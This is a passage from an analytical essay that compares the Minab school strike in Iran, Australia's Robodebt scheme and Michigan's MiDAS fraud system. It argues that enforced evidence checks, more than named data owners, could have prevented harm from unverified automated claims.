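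The second was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams of these specialists, and Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. The officials involved in the investigation said that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, and they blamed both the cuts and a decision not to include the group in planning. These specialists map schools and homes near a target, so they seem the most likely people to have noticed a playground, but the officials couldn't say whether a review by them would have been enough.

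### Whether an enforced check was feasible

A wrongful strike kills people and nobody can undo it, so any reasonable consequence threshold would have required a fresh check of every building on the list. The practical objection is the time these checks would take. If an analyst needed an hour to compare one target with recent satellite images and public maps, a thousand targets would take 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 people. The senators' letter notes that the administration spent weeks planning the war.

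A complete update takes far longer. When the Pentagon began refreshing several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017, it used satellites to get new images and needed more than a year to update the critical information. But a gate needs only a quick comparison. It could have let through the targets that the comparison supported and held the ones that looked different, including the school, which had looked different for about nine years. Commanders could still have overridden a hold, but only for one building at a time, which is harder than setting aside a general warning about old data.

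The laws of war already require a similar check. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and that a serious violation committed deliberately or recklessly is a war crime. On 17 September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It found that the US went beyond negligence and acted recklessly when it failed to update the intelligence and confirm the building's use, because it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also said the US had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

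That last detail doesn't appear in the accounts from US officials. If it is correct, the strike depended on two unchecked claims, and confirming that a commander was present would not have settled whether the building was full of children. The mission's findings are not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected them.

Lessons from the strike also seem to have spread slowly. Cohen's sources said that Centcom restricted what it learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used it. As of early July, the Pentagon also had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Either way, other entries in the same databases might have had the same fault, and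 the people relying on them needed to know within days.

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australian law requires most working-age benefits to be calculated fortnight by fortnight, so a person who earns well until December and then loses the job can lawfully claim from January. The Department of Human Services, which paid these benefits, compared the earnings recipients reported with annual figures from the tax office. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt, it asked recipients to explain any difference. If they didn't, its software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as their actual earnings in each one.

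Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then earned nothing and claimed benefits from January to June. The software would spread the earnings evenly over the 26 fortnights of the tax year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. It would then treat A$13,000 as undeclared earnings from the 13 fortnights on benefits and calculate a debt from it.

In this example, the tax office's total and everything the recipient had reported were correct. The software created the false claim, "this person earned A$1,000 in each fortnight", when it divided one number by another. Taking more care over the tax records would not have prevented the error, and the claim had not gone out of date, because it was never true.

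Before Robodebt, staff usually asked employers for pay records when the two figures disagreed, and used averaging much less often. Robodebt passed that work to recipients, who sometimes had to find payslips from five years earlier, and failing to reply counted against them. Deanna Amato had moved house and missed the letters, so she learned of her debt of about A$2,750 when the government took her tax refund. After she went to court, the department obtained proper pay information and recalculated the debt as A$1.48.

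Besides the individual figures, the scheme relied on a more general claim, that the law allowed the department to raise debts this way. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes traced the history of that claim in a report published in July 2023. The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while a second department, Social Services, was responsible for the policy and the legislation.

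Lawyers at Social Services warned in late 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year still said no new legislation was needed, and did not mention averaging. The Commission found that this misled Cabinet. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had failed in his responsibility to make sure the proposal was lawful.

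Another warning came in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the department didn't appeal and went on averaging in other cases. In August 2018 Social Services received a draft opinion from the law firm Clayton Utz that was also unfavourable, and left it as a draft. The scheme continued until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that it lacked a lawful basis.

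When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people. It refunded the money and paid A$112 million in the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Commission calculated that the scheme, which was meant to save billions, had cost A$565 million more than it recovered. It also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

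A claim record for one averaged fortnight would have shown a division sum as the source, a blank for the last check, and "unknown" as the evidence grade. A gate could then have blocked the debt until a payslip, a bank statement or an employer's reply confirmed what the person earned in the fortnights concerned.

That would have made the scheme much smaller, which is probably why its designers didn't want it. The department had previously handled about 20,000 such cases a year. At that rate, it would have taken more than 21 years to reach all 433,000 people. With a consequence threshold, it could have used those checks on the largest discrepancies and dropped the rest. It would have collected less money from each annual batch of tax data, but only from people who actually owed it.

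It is less clear that a named owner would have helped. The responsible departments already had the legal warnings in writing. An owner for the claim "averaging is lawful" would have had to record the 2014 advice as an open doubt, and might have found it harder to leave the 2018 opinion unfinished. But the owner would have worked for people who had already promised the savings. Unless the owner could suspend the scheme without their consent, recording the doubt would probably not have stopped it.

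### MiDAS and the accusation of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared what people had reported when claiming benefits with records from their employers. When the two disagreed, it sent a short questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information. People had about ten days to reply. Many had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked the online accounts where the agency sent its questions. If they didn't reply, the software could find them guilty of fraud without involving anyone at the agency.

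A mismatch often had an innocent cause. Federal court records describe how Michigan's MiDAS system spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter across the weeks in it, so a person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have worked while claiming. Robodebt later made the same mistake over longer periods.

Each accusation relied on three claims: the two records differed, the claimant had therefore earned money in a week on benefits, and the claimant had lied about it. The first was usually correct, the second was an inference, and neither database contained any evidence for the third. Yet the third claim allowed the agency to add a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. A claimant who had been overpaid $1,000 could owe another $4,000, plus interest, and the agency could take this from wages and tax refunds.

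The employer originated the wage figure, but had reported it for the quarter and did not know that software would divide it among weeks. Nobody owned the weekly figure or the conclusion about intent. The agency also cut about a third of its staff around the time it introduced MiDAS, which left fewer people to answer questions from the accused.

After lawsuits and complaints, the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone in 2015 and reviewed the software's past decisions. An initial review of 22,427 cases the software had decided alone found that 93% of the decisions were wrong. The agency had a fuller count by August 2017.

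| Who made the finding of fraud | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, the two groups included about 44,000 false accusations. The agency didn't assign cases to the groups at random, so the difference between their error rates doesn't show how much staff helped. But even when staff took part, 44% of the findings were wrong, possibly because staff looked at the same mismatch that had misled the software.

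The agency had refunded about $21 million by August 2017. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled, in a case brought by Grant Bauserman and others, that people could seek damages from the state for taking their money without due process. In October of that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

A gate would have needed two rules to prevent most of this. First, the agency must hold the action when a questionnaire goes unanswered, because that shows only that nobody replied. Second, a penalty must require stronger evidence than a repayment. The agency could have asked for $1,000 back after confirming the weekly wages with the employer, but before adding $4,000 it should have needed actual evidence of intent and a named official to assess it. In October 2015 the US Department of Labor told states that a computer match alone was not enough to establish an overpayment. Congress had written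 that principle into the Computer Matching Act for federal benefits in 1988.

### An owner's name and an enforced check

The two methods would have done different work in each case.

| Case | What a named owner could have changed | What needed an enforced check |
|---|---|---|
| Minab | The 2019 remark would have had somewhere to go | An outdated entry would have kept the building off the strike list until somebody looked at it again |
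| Robodebt | One official would have had to answer the legal warnings | No debt without evidence of earnings in the fortnights concerned |
| MiDAS | Someone could have noticed innocent people being accused and asked why | No penalty without evidence of intent |

Naming an owner would probably have made the most difference at Minab in 2019, when someone already had the right information but no reliable way to deliver it. Naming one then would have taken little effort, and the owner would have had almost seven years to act. An owner would have mattered less by February 2026, when commanders had reportedly seen the warnings. Without the power to put a target on hold, an owner could only have sent them another warning.

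In the two benefits cases, most of the correct information about each person was in payslips, bank records and employers' payrolls, not in the agency's files. Naming an official as the owner of 433,000 averaged incomes would have made that official a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors in far more records than anyone could have checked. Only a rule that stopped the software until the evidence arrived would have protected people, whether or not an official was named.

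Such a rule must also be one that the people it restrains can't remove or waive. The Australian and Michigan agencies once had staff who looked into discrepancies, but managers removed that step because it was slow. At Minab, the same chain of command that wanted the targets could treat vetting as optional. Outside pressure, much of it from the courts, eventually ended both benefits schemes, but only after years of false debts. A legal requirement that applies before the action, and that the action owner can't waive, would have worked sooner. The measures Congress was considering in October would compel the Pentagon to release its report on Minab, but would not require it to vet every target.

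A check can be enforced and still be a bad one. People reviewed the entry for the Minab building at several points, and staff took part in 22,589 of Michigan's fraud findings. A gate that required only that a review had taken place would have let most of these through.

All of these judgements come from cases that people studied because they went wrong, so they are less secure than they look. Suppose an investigation found that commanders had ignored a warning before nine out of ten mistaken strikes. If they had also ignored one before nine out of ten correct strikes, the warnings would have been useless for telling the two apart. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many of the other targets hit that day had equally old entries that were still accurate. Similarly, the analyst's remark stands out now because of what happened, but analysts may have written thousands of other remarks in 2019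 that rightly led nowhere.

Failures can also have causes that neither method addresses. In a letter of 8 October, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked about an explosion that killed five people at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak. They cited a report that US aircraft had aimed at a nearby communications complex and that one weapon had missed. If the report is right, every fact about the target could have been correct.

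Evidence about checks that succeeded would settle more, but organisations seldom publish it. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. Judging the feature would require knowing how many targets it examined, how many of its alarms were false, and how many outdated entries it missed.
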